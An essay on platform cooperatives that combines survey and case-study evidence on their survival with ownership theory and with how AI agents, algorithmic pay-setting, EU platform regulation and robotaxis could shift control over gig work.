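The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's online directory listed 643 projects in 53 countries in November 2025. It labelled only 295 as cooperatives, and the others included researchers, federations and support groups. To find out how many were working businesses, Tortorici (2025), in *Mapping Platform Cooperatives*, approached about 245 organisations in 2024, and 86 replied. He counted 27 as active platform cooperatives, meaning that they followed cooperative principles at least partly, operated mainly online,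 connected different groups of users and had some business.

If the organisations that didn't reply were like those that did, about 77 of the 245 would be active platform cooperatives. The true figure is probably lower, because people seldom fill in questionnaires for a business that has closed. Tortorici also names 64 platforms that had failed or become inactive. Comparing 64 with 27 wouldn't give a failure rate, because the 27 include only platforms that answered.

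Most of the 27 platforms are tiny. Seventeen had revenue of $100,000 or less in 2023, and 14 of those had less than $50,000, which would barely pay one salary in most rich countries. Six took in more than $1 million. Three of these sold software or web services, two provided transport and one licensed media. Of the five platforms that named delivery as a main service, none reached $1 million and four took in $100,000 or less.

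They had also raised little money. Fourteen had received $100,000 or less since they began, and only three had received more than $1 million. Of the funding sources listed in the survey, members' contributions and grants were the most important, and almost nothing came from banks or venture capitalists.

When asked to rank their three biggest problems, 15 of the 27 put access to finance first. A shortage of customers came next, followed by getting members to take part. Management problems came last, scoring about as much as a single first-place vote. This seems to support the view that management isn't what holds cooperatives back, but founders and managers filled in the questionnaire and may have been reluctant to blame themselves. They may also have overstated the role of finance, because a platform with few customers will have trouble borrowing, whoever owns it.

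The answers contain other errors too. Two members of one cooperative each completed the survey without knowing the other had done so, and they disagreed about how many workers and members it had. Not all 27 are worker-owned in the usual sense. Seven had registered as worker cooperatives, and 15 said member-owners were their largest group of workers.

Eighteen of the 27 platforms registered between 2016 and 2021, and only three in the following two years. Interest may have faded, or Tortorici may have missed the newest platforms, which could easily have happened because he took most of his contacts from a directory as it stood in January 2024.

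### Which kinds of work suit them

*The feasibility of platform cooperatives in the gig economy* (Bunders, Arets and colleagues, 2022) sorts gig workers' cooperatives by whether they own a platform and whether they employ their members.

| | Members are self-employed | Cooperative employs its members |
|---|---|---|
| Owns no platform | De Coöperatie (Dutch freelance journalists) | Smart (Belgian freelancers) |
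| Owns a platform | Taxiapp (London taxi drivers) | Up & Go (New York cleaners) |

Members of a cooperative that has no platform of its own still depend on someone else's platform. Smart employed Deliveroo couriers and gave them the rights of employees, until Deliveroo ended the agreement after 18 months. Taxiapp's drivers can set their own commission, but each bears most of the risk of a bad month. The Colorado drivers' cooperative, which rents its app, falls somewhere between these two cases.

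Bunders and colleagues considered which kinds of gig work suit worker-owned platforms. They looked for six obstacles: low pay, starting from nothing, complex software, members who work very different hours, members scattered around the world, and rivals that the public doesn't object to. They concluded that taxi rides and professional work such as interpreting were the most promising. Food delivery, home care and online micro-tasks (small jobs such as labelling images) looked much harder.

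The low revenue of the delivery platforms in Tortorici's survey fits this prediction. The case for taxis is weaker because it assumes that most drivers work full time, and many app drivers don't. The evidence on the obstacles also comes from earlier research on each sector rather than from the cooperatives themselves, except for whether a cooperative had started from nothing.

### Old cooperatives with new apps

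Bunders lists the 31 European and North American cooperatives behind this analysis in his thesis. He marks eight as failed, based on whether their website or app still worked. Green Taxi, Drive Taxis Cardiff and the Interpreting Collective, which he marks as active, are on Tortorici's later list of inactive platforms. Together, the two lists show a difference in survival between platforms that grew out of existing cooperatives and those that didn't.

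| Origin | Platforms | Failed or inactive by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing cooperatives | 10 | 0 |
| Started from nothing | 21 | 11 |

If closures had been equally likely in both groups, the chance that all eleven would be start-ups is about one in 240.

This comparison is biased toward the older cooperatives. A taxi cooperative that has operated for decades is already past the years in which many businesses fail. If it tries an app and abandons it, it becomes an ordinary taxi cooperative again, and nobody records a failed platform. Some of the ten may also have closed without either researcher noticing.

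Cotabo, a long-established taxi cooperative in Bologna, is one of the ten, and it answered Tortorici's survey in 2024. Bunders points out that cooperatives like this have to pay only for the software and can use past profits for it. They also already have drivers and passengers, whom a new platform has to recruit. Doc Servizi, an Italian cooperative for creative workers with more than 6,000 members, dates from the 1990s and added its platform later.

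The eleven closures among 21 start-ups mean little without a similar count for conventional start-ups. If half of the investor-owned apps for taxis, cleaning and odd jobs from the same years have also closed, worker ownership made little difference to survival. Nobody seems to have made that count. Conventional firms do fail in these markets too. *Chained to the App* (Schreyer, 2024) describes how Deliveroo left Germany and a competitor bought up the other food delivery services there.

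### Photographs that sell more than once

Stocksy, the photographers' cooperative, started from scratch in 2013 in Victoria, Canada, with 220 photographers and has since grown to 1,900 in 85 countries, according to Love's *Co-op Stands Out In Stock Photo Industry*. Its advisers and staff are also members, in separate classes. It was still operating in December 2026, when *More than a trend report*, published by It's Nice That, covered its latest annual report on images.

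Stocksy does not need a dispatch system like Uber's. A photographer takes a picture once, and customers anywhere can buy a licence to use it for years afterwards, whether or not the photographer is nearby or available. Supervision is also simple, because the agency can look at the finished work. Digital Trends reported that Stocksy chose photographers for their artistic eye as well as their technique.

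Stocksy pays photographers 50 per cent of an ordinary sale and 75 per cent of an extended licence, so it keeps half of most sales. Photographers accept this because other agencies pay them 30 per cent or less, according to The Independent's *Stocksy United*. On a $100 sale, Stocksy can pay the photographer $20 more than such a rival and still have $50 for staff, software and marketing. A drivers' cooperative that pays more than its rivals has much less left for these costs, because rivals such as Uber keep only 20 or 30 per cent of each fare.

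Stocksy's revenue doubled in 2015 to $7.9 million, when it had about 20 full-time employees. In 2017 it paid $5.7 million in royalties and $300,000 in dividends, according to GDUSA, a graphic design magazine. If it had about 1,000 photographers that year, they averaged $5,700 each in royalties, so most of them presumably had other income. Stocksy's *Patronage* (2021) announced a record payment to members of $568,000. Stocksy has repaid its founders' loan and shared profits for years without continuing grants, so it comes close to being competitive in the sense used here. It charges more than its rivals, but customers evidently think the pictures are worth it.

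Members also gained the right to vote each year on whether to freeze membership. Existing members have a reason to freeze it because newcomers compete with them for sales, just as extra drivers lower everyone's fares in the appendix to Belloc's model.

These financial figures all predate the spread of AI image generators, which threaten Stocksy's product rather than its management. Love reports that Stocksy refuses AI-generated pictures and that some customers stay because they need images made by people and cleared for legal use. Conventional agencies have copied Stocksy's style, but they are having trouble too. The United Nations of Photography's *Stock Photography* (2026) says the conventional agency Getty Images plans to restructure under Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep trading.

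### Cleaners who share a booking site

Up & Go has far less money. Six cleaning cooperatives own this New York booking platform, according to Hell Gate, a local news site. They used to find customers through methods such as flyers, as MIT Solve's *Up & Go* explains, and the platform gave them online marketing, booking and customer records. Customers can see the price and book ahead, so the software doesn't have to find a cleaner within minutes.

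The members set prices together. The cooperatives keep 95 per cent of what customers pay, and the other 5 per cent pays for technology and customer service, according to *Up & Go*. If 49 members each cleaned for 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $25 an hour, customers would pay about $1.2 million a year. The platform would receive about $61,000 of that, roughly enough for one employee but hardly enough to have built its own software.

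Barclays' *Up & Go “allows us to compete”* (2017) describes the bank's investment in Up & Go, a platform that a local nonprofit, the Center for Family Life, helped to develop with a technology cooperative. Barclays put members' pay at $21 an hour, compared with about $10 before they joined a cooperative. The International Cooperative Alliance's *AROUNDTHEWORLD.COOP #8* gives a smaller advantage, 25 per cent over the local industry average. Both organisations support the project, and neither figure separates the effect of the platform from the effect of belonging to a cooperative.

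The platform has also stayed small. The Platform Co-op Directory listed 50 workers and 49 members in March 2024, seven years after its launch. It has offered regular cleaning to offices, medical practices and apartment buildings as well as households, according to UHAB's *Up & Go*. It is unclear whether the platform is still taking bookings in 2026.

### Couriers who talk to a dispatcher

CoopCycle began in France in 2016 and lets only democratically run courier groups use its software. Tortorici put the federation at around 40 cooperatives in December 2025. Members can't edit the code, but they can propose changes and discuss them with other users. Couriers told Schreyer that CoopCycle's developers often fix urgent faults within minutes.

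Sharing software doesn't protect every local business. Tortorici lists French courier cooperatives in Saint-Étienne, Orléans and Tours as inactive, although he doesn't say which of them used CoopCycle.

Schreyer compares a multinational food delivery company with one German collective that uses the app. Six former Deliveroo workers started the collective, and by January 2021 it had 15 members, eight of them full time. Most of the full-time members worked either on the road or at home as dispatchers. A courier with a problem could agree on a different plan with the dispatcher. The app served mainly as a shared task list. It didn't score couriers, and it let them refuse orders. It could also track them live, but the members left tracking off because customers who watch a courier on a map can't tell a flat tyre from a rest. All the members met every two weeks to make decisions.

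The multinational's app tracked couriers throughout their shifts and used bonuses to influence how they worked. Couriers who contacted the office with a problem often waited a long time for an answer. But people still did much of the managing. Software planned the shifts, and a separate team then adjusted them. Schreyer estimates that the company had 7,000 to 10,000 couriers in Germany and 1,000 to 2,000 other employees, or one for every 3.5 to 10 couriers. Many of those employees presumably sold to restaurants or wrote software, but the company still had a management class.

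The collective's way of working probably wouldn't suit a company of that size, because a dispatcher can know 14 colleagues well but not 7,000. Talking everything through was also hard on the members, who described arguments becoming personal and feeling never quite off duty. Everybody had a vote, but long-standing members had more influence than new ones.

More worryingly, the collective paid its members the equivalent of the minimum wage, and because they were self-employed, they supplied their own equipment and covered their own expenses. Some didn't record all their hours. The multinational's couriers were at least employees. The collective may therefore have survived partly because people who believed in it worked for little, which wouldn't make it competitive. Schreyer spoke to only a few of its members, between 2019 and 2021, so other courier cooperatives may do better.

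### What the survivors share

| Cooperative | What it grew from | How a job reaches a worker | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocksy | A founders' loan | Customer buys a finished picture | December 2026 |
| Up & Go | Cleaning cooperatives, with a bank and a nonprofit | Customer books ahead | March 2024 |
| CoopCycle | Courier cooperatives | Varies; a member dispatches in the German collective | December 2025 |
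| Cotabo | A taxi cooperative | App matches passenger and taxi | 2024 |

Three of the four were built on existing cooperatives, so they started with some customers and, perhaps as important, members who already knew one another. Bunders concludes that platform cooperatives do best with a stable workforce whose members are similar and socially connected, and that such workforces are uncommon in gig work.

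A high price per job seems to help a platform grow but isn't necessary for survival. Most of the survey's six largest earners sell software or media, which can cost one customer hundreds or thousands of dollars. Taxi rides, cleaning and bicycle deliveries are much cheaper, but cooperatives have lasted in all three. The cleaning and delivery cooperatives have mostly stayed small, and grants or very modest pay have kept some of them open. It also helps if customers can wait, as Stocksy's and Up & Go's can.

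No evidence links more automation to survival. Seven of the survey's 27 active platforms did not collect or use any data from their online activity. AppJusto, the Brazilian platform that the Consortium praised for publishing its code, answered the survey but had failed by the time Tortorici published the results.

The start-ups on Bunders's list show the same pattern. Of the eleven in taxis or delivery, which need software that can match people in real time, seven have closed or become inactive, compared with four of the ten in simpler lines of work. Two more closures in the second group would nearly remove the difference, and the grouping reflects the software the work requires rather than the quality of each cooperative's software. Among taxi cooperatives, which all need software that does much the same job, five of the eight start-ups have closed or become inactive, while neither list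 shows a closure among the five older cooperatives.

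## Who controls economic activity when AI does the coordinating

The cooperatives that have lasted mostly use software for narrow jobs, such as taking bookings or listing the day's orders. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can do much more of a manager's work. In 2026, agents hired staff, ordered stock and set prices in real shops. If they become good at this, almost any small business could rent an AI manager, and the argument first made about taxi apps would also apply to cafés, cleaning firms and factories.

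### An AI with a shop to run

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in spring 2026. The company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people full time.

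The business has done badly so far. Luna made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. Early on, the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and made about $2,000 in sales, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. The difference wasn't all lost, because the shop could still sell the remaining stock. But a visitor in September found no customers and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which reposted an SFGATE article.

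Luna also struggled with supervision. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it dismissed the worker. Most human managers would probably have acted sooner.

An Andon Labs café in Stockholm seems to have started better. Its AI agent, Mona, had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations, and trade boomed, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Some customers presumably came out of curiosity about the AI, so the early trade may not last.

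Andon Labs is fairly clearly in charge of the San Francisco shop, even though an AI agent, Luna, manages it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), and it could presumably replace Luna or close the shop. If the two workers owned the business instead, they could use the same agent under their own control, but they would have had to raise the $100,000 and bear the losses.

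### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the best-known theory of why it matters who owns an asset. They start from the fact that no contract covers everything, and treat owning an asset as having residual control over it, which is the right to make any decision about the asset that contracts don't cover.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term coal contract that doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, the mine can save money by supplying high-ash coal, which costs the plant more to burn. The plant can't easily bring in coal from elsewhere, so the mine can demand a high price for switching back to low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up. An owner who expects it may build the plant midway between several mines, even though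 transporting the coal then costs more.

The plant could avoid this by buying the mine, but then the mine's manager would need permission to try out her ideas. She would expect the new owner to take part of the gain, so she would have less reason to come up with ideas.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives a numerical example of how ownership affects the incentive to invest in a skill. A chef on a luxury yacht can pay $100 to learn a new cuisine. His cooking would then be worth $240 to a tycoon, who is the only possible customer. Nobody can write a contract for this in advance, so everyone whose agreement is necessary splits the $240 equally afterwards. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get only $80, so he doesn't learn. If the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, the two of them can replace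 the skipper. The chef would then get $120, so he learns.

In this theory, an owner's power comes from being able to stop others from using the asset. A ride-hailing driver may own her car, but she can't work without the platform. The platform's owner can deactivate her account, so it can claim part of what she earns from knowing the city well.

Hart and Moore's framework implies that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner, and that an asset should belong to people who are irreplaceable. A platform can easily replace one driver but not all of them at once. This seems to be a reason for drivers to own the platform jointly, and the framework includes worker cooperatives as a special case.

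In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Bengt Holmstrom, who proved the theorem about teams, objects that the model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Most firms own nearly everything they use, and their employees own hardly any of it. He suggests that owning assets lets a firm control who may make contracts about them. This explanation fits Uber better than the yacht example does, because Uber sets the terms for both drivers and passengers. The basic model also assumes that people can afford to buy whatever they ought to own, but most drivers can't.

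### A manager with three owners

An automated manager has at least three parts, and they can belong to different people. The code connects the manager to bookings, payments and messages. The data record the customers, the jobs and who did them. The AI model uses all this to decide what to do. Even Andon Labs doesn't own every part of Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models.

A worker-owned firm could therefore own its data, rent the code from one company and depend on another for the model. Owning one part may not help much if someone else can switch off another part, as the New York drivers found when their app went offline because of an unpaid Google bill.

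Suppose, using Hart and Moore's numbers, that a cleaning cooperative could spend $100 teaching its automated manager which cleaners suit which homes, and that this would be worth $240. If it could replace neither its code supplier nor its model supplier, it would have to share the $240 equally with both. Its share would be $80, so it wouldn't spend the money. If it could easily switch to another model but not to other code, it would get $120 and go ahead. If it could easily replace both, it would keep the whole $240, apart from the suppliers' ordinary fees.

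Suppliers don't usually haggle over each improvement like this, but they can raise their prices once a customer has built a business around their product. The size of the increase depends on competition. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, expects several competing models, and perhaps open ones, to limit any developer's power. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are less sure, because training a large model has high fixed costs, and if companies that sell agents need their own models, there may be few such companies.

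Changing the model may also be easier than changing everything else. An agent built to work with several models could probably switch between them much faster than the Colorado drivers' cooperative changed apps, although somebody would have to check whether the new model treated staff or customers differently.

Ownership of the data may be less secure than it looks. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* points out that an asset has many attributes, and other people may capture some of them if the owner can't easily measure and enforce its rights. A cooperative might legally own its booking records while a supplier used them to improve a service for the cooperative's rivals, and the members would have trouble finding out. A cooperative that can't afford to own everything should probably start with its customer records and the right to take them elsewhere.

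### Whether AI agents favour small firms or large ones

Economists disagree about whether AI agents will spread control or concentrate it. Agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them, all very cheaply. Applying Coase's reasoning, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) expect big changes in what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. If agents cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of management, firms should get smaller.

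Shahidi and colleagues don't go as far as predicting this, and they warn that cheap agents can also clog a market. If everyone can send a hundred tailored job applications, employers will find it harder to pick out the good ones.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to lead to more central control. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather everything that people on the spot know, such as which journeys will leave with a half-empty vehicle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument because it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more data at once.

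Their model builds on Hart and Moore's. Local managers and a head office each decide how much effort to put into the business, and either the managers or the head office can own the assets. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is more efficient when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of local managers, and K is the number the head office can keep track of. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office directs all the assets together. α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without the head office. As AI raises K, the right-hand side falls, and central ownership becomes more likely to be the better arrangement.

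Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used software at its headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Most of this decline happened before modern AI, and large chains' buying power may explain much of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that when Anthropic let a model run a small shop, the shop made no profit.

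Goldfarb replies that know-how can also move from the centre to local businesses. A café chain's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many of its branches' decisions. An independent café owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock has less need for the chain. Goldfarb also cites Amazon's marketplace and the online shop software Shopify as examples of central coordination that leaves business decisions to millions of small sellers. The Amazon example seems to support both sides, because sellers decide what to stock but Amazon sets their fees and search rankings.

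None of these economists discusses worker cooperatives directly. Their arguments have roughly these implications for the four premises behind the case for worker ownership:

| Premise | Shahidi and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional firms won because they managed more cheaply | No view, since agents cut costs for any owner | No view, but local knowledge used to protect small firms |
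| Software now does the managing | Increasingly, for searching, negotiating and checking | Increasingly, with people still better at rare cases |
| A cooperative can have the software on equal terms | Doubtful if a few suppliers control the models | Doubtful if large firms gain more from pooling data |
| No other handicap is large enough to matter | Finding customers gets cheaper, unless platforms steer them | Being small becomes a bigger handicap |

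### Six cleaning cooperatives and a shopping assistant

Up & Go, a New York booking platform owned by six cleaning cooperatives, is a good test of both theories. If a customer's AI agent could request a quote from every cleaner in Brooklyn, the cooperatives might not need a booking site.

But an individual cleaner might not need her cooperative either. Her own agent could find customers, keep her accounts and chase late payments. Markets that are easier to use therefore threaten cooperatives as well as conventional firms. On her own, though, she would face customers' agents that can hold many negotiations at once and haggle indefinitely. She might then regret losing the prices that the members used to set together.

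A lot depends on who controls the customer's agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer controls and can use on any site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on that platform, but it can steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform's owner. A large platform whose assistant handled most cleaning bookings could charge cooperatives for sending them work. A 15 per cent fee would take $15 from a $100 job, compared with Up & Go's $5.

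In the formula, each of the six cooperatives counts as a local manager and the booking platform as the head office, so N is 6. Suppose a cooperative could get half the ordinary value of its extra effort on its own, so α is 0.5. If the platform could keep track of only two cooperatives, central ownership would be sure to win only if coordination made their effort more than 5.1 times as valuable. If AI let the platform keep track of all six, the threshold would fall to 1.7.

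Even 1.7 seems high for cleaning. One clean kitchen doesn't make another more valuable, and central planning mainly reduces travel and finds cover when a cleaner is ill. Falling short of the threshold suggests that cleaning is less likely to centralise than a supermarket chain, whose branches share warehouses and suppliers. It doesn't prove that local ownership is better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

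The threshold depends heavily on α, which connects the two theories. If customers can reach cleaners only through one company's assistant, a cooperative can earn almost nothing without it, so α is close to zero and any benefit from coordination favours central ownership. If customers' own agents can find the cooperative directly, α is higher. Agents could therefore leave many small firms doing the cleaning while giving one or two assistants most of the control over who gets work.

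But central control doesn't have to mean investor control. The six cooperatives already own their head office jointly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers whether the centre should own the assets, but not who should own the centre. A cooperative can also grow, but each member's vote then counts for less.

Ownership of the centre may also affect whether workers share what they know. Suppose a cleaner spends an hour, worth $25, recording which surfaces in a home stain easily and where the spare key is. A colleague can then take over when she is ill, which saves the firm $60 over a year. In a company, she would not automatically get any of that saving, and the notes would make her easier to replace. In a cooperative of 50 that shares its surplus equally, she would get $1.20. Since this is much less than $25, either firm would have to pay her for the hour. But she may be more willing to hand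 over the notes in a cooperative, where she can vote against anyone who wants to use them to cut her pay.

### How Uber changed its cut

Uber's drivers have no say over the software that sets their pay. In Britain, Uber at first kept a fixed 20 per cent of each fare, and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. The software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time and other factors, some of which Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

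In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with a workers' organisation to study how drivers' pay changed. British law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers contributed theirs, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the change, the median share of the fare that Uber kept rose, and on some trips it reached 50 per cent. On a £20 fare, the driver would then get £10, compared with £15 at the old rate. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour, and pay per trip became harder to predict.

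Drivers also spent more time waiting. Uber pays them only once they accept a trip, so it can shorten pickup times by adding drivers without paying for the extra idle time. Members of a cooperative would do that waiting themselves, so they would presumably want fewer drivers.

The drivers in the study were volunteers, and a comparison of earnings before and after the change can't rule out other causes, such as more people driving for Uber. Responding to press reports of similar cuts, an Uber spokesman said the company's share, averaged over a week, had been stable for years. But no one disputes that Uber replaced a fixed percentage with a formula that drivers can't see. It had the right to do so, much as Hart's coal mine had the right to change its coal.

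This makes owning a platform more valuable to drivers, because ownership would protect them against the next change, but starting one is no easier.

### Rules that limit the owner

Governments can also protect workers by settling some of what contracts leave open. The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so its effects can't be measured yet.

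The directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons and a review. At least every two years, platforms must assess how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The directive also makes it easier for workers to claim employee status, by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls them.

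Human oversight could become a formality if overseers approve whatever the software recommends. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring that overseers have the training and authority to overrule the software, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. An overseer who must review 500 recommendations a day may still approve nearly all of them.

American rules vary by state. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1424* (2026), as introduced, would stop ride-hailing companies from altering passengers' ratings or filling in missing ones. Companies could still delete ratings that reflect fraud or bias, and drivers could challenge deactivations through the company's own process.

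The same bill would require a criminal record check on every driver every six months. Platforms with 1,500 or more drivers would have to pay for the checks. The Colorado cooperative has about 1,200 drivers and would be exempt, but somebody would still have to pay. At $30 a check, two checks a year for each driver would cost $72,000, or $3 for each of the cooperative's 24,000 or so annual rides. Because the checks cost the same for every driver, they cost more per ride on a platform whose drivers get few rides.

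Laws like these don't give workers ownership of the platform, and they may make ownership less attractive. In Hansmann's terms, they lower the cost of dealing with a company by contract. A driver who can already get reasons for a decision, a review of it and an honest rating has less to gain from owning the company.

### When the car drives itself

Konczal argued for driver ownership on the grounds that drivers already supply the cars and do the work. With robotaxis, drivers do neither. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 2,500 robotaxis in the United States in November 2025 and has probably added many since. By early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week. That February it raised $16 billion, about 10,000 times as much as the New York cooperative raised in its crowdfunding campaign.

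The $60,000 that would pay for Belloc's small app might not buy a single robotaxi. Suppose each robotaxi costs $100,000 and provides 20 rides a day. A fleet of 100 would cost $10 million and provide 730,000 rides a year. If a cooperative paid ten percentage points more for its capital than an investor, it would pay an extra $1.37 a ride. The same difference in rates would have added 36 cents a ride to the cost of the New York cooperative's software. The robotaxi cooperative could perhaps afford the extra $1.37 because it would have no drivers to pay, but its investor-owned rivals would also save on drivers.

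Cooperatives might raise outside money more easily if they offered investors some control. Hart describes contracts in which a venture capitalist gains votes only if the firm's earnings fall below a set level. Under such a contract, members could run a robotaxi cooperative as long as its earnings stayed above that level. But new transport businesses often lose money for years, so the members might lose control early on.

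It is also unclear who the workers would be. If 20 people cleaned, charged and repaired the 100 cars, each would have to put in $500,000 for them to own the fleet outright. Former drivers could invest too, but they would no longer work in the business. Hart and Moore's theory gives little support to worker ownership here, because it implies that assets should go to people whom nobody can replace, and a robotaxi replaces the driver. The remaining reasons for drivers to own the fleet are more about fairness than efficiency.

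### Who else might own the fleet

A city could reserve some robotaxi permits for cooperatives of former drivers. This would compensate people who lose their work, but they would be putting their savings into a permit whose value depends on keeping competitors out. New York taxi licences sold for around $1 million in 2014 and lost most of their value after Uber arrived.

Individuals could own the cars. In 2019 Elon Musk proposed that Tesla owners add their cars to a robotaxi network when they weren't using them, with Tesla keeping 25 to 30 per cent of the revenue. But a robotaxi is useless without its driving software, so the company that owned the software could raise its share later. The car's owner would be in much the same position as an Uber driver, but would do less work and risk more money.

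Passengers could own the service instead. If 100,000 people each put in $100, they could buy the 100 cars. Their interests would be fairly similar, since nearly all of them would want low fares and short waits, and there would be no drivers to disagree with. But a passenger who takes one ride a month has little reason to vote or monitor the managers, and people could use the service without joining.

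A public transit agency could also run robotaxis alongside its buses. It could borrow at lower interest rates than a cooperative and send cars to suburbs that a company would neglect. But taxpayers would bear the losses, politicians might hold fares down before elections, and the agency would probably still rent the driving software from a company like Waymo.

A wider proposal leaves companies in charge and shares out their profits. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention social wealth funds, which would hold assets on the public's behalf, and universal dividends. Such a payment could be small for a displaced driver. Uber's 2024 operating profit was 25 cents a trip, so someone who used to provide 2,400 rides a year would get $600 if she received all the profit on that many trips. Robotaxi companies might earn much more per ride because they don't pay drivers, unless competition forces them to pass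 most of the saving on to passengers. Unless a fund used its votes, it would give the public a residual claim without residual control, and the companies would still decide fares and which neighbourhoods the cars served.
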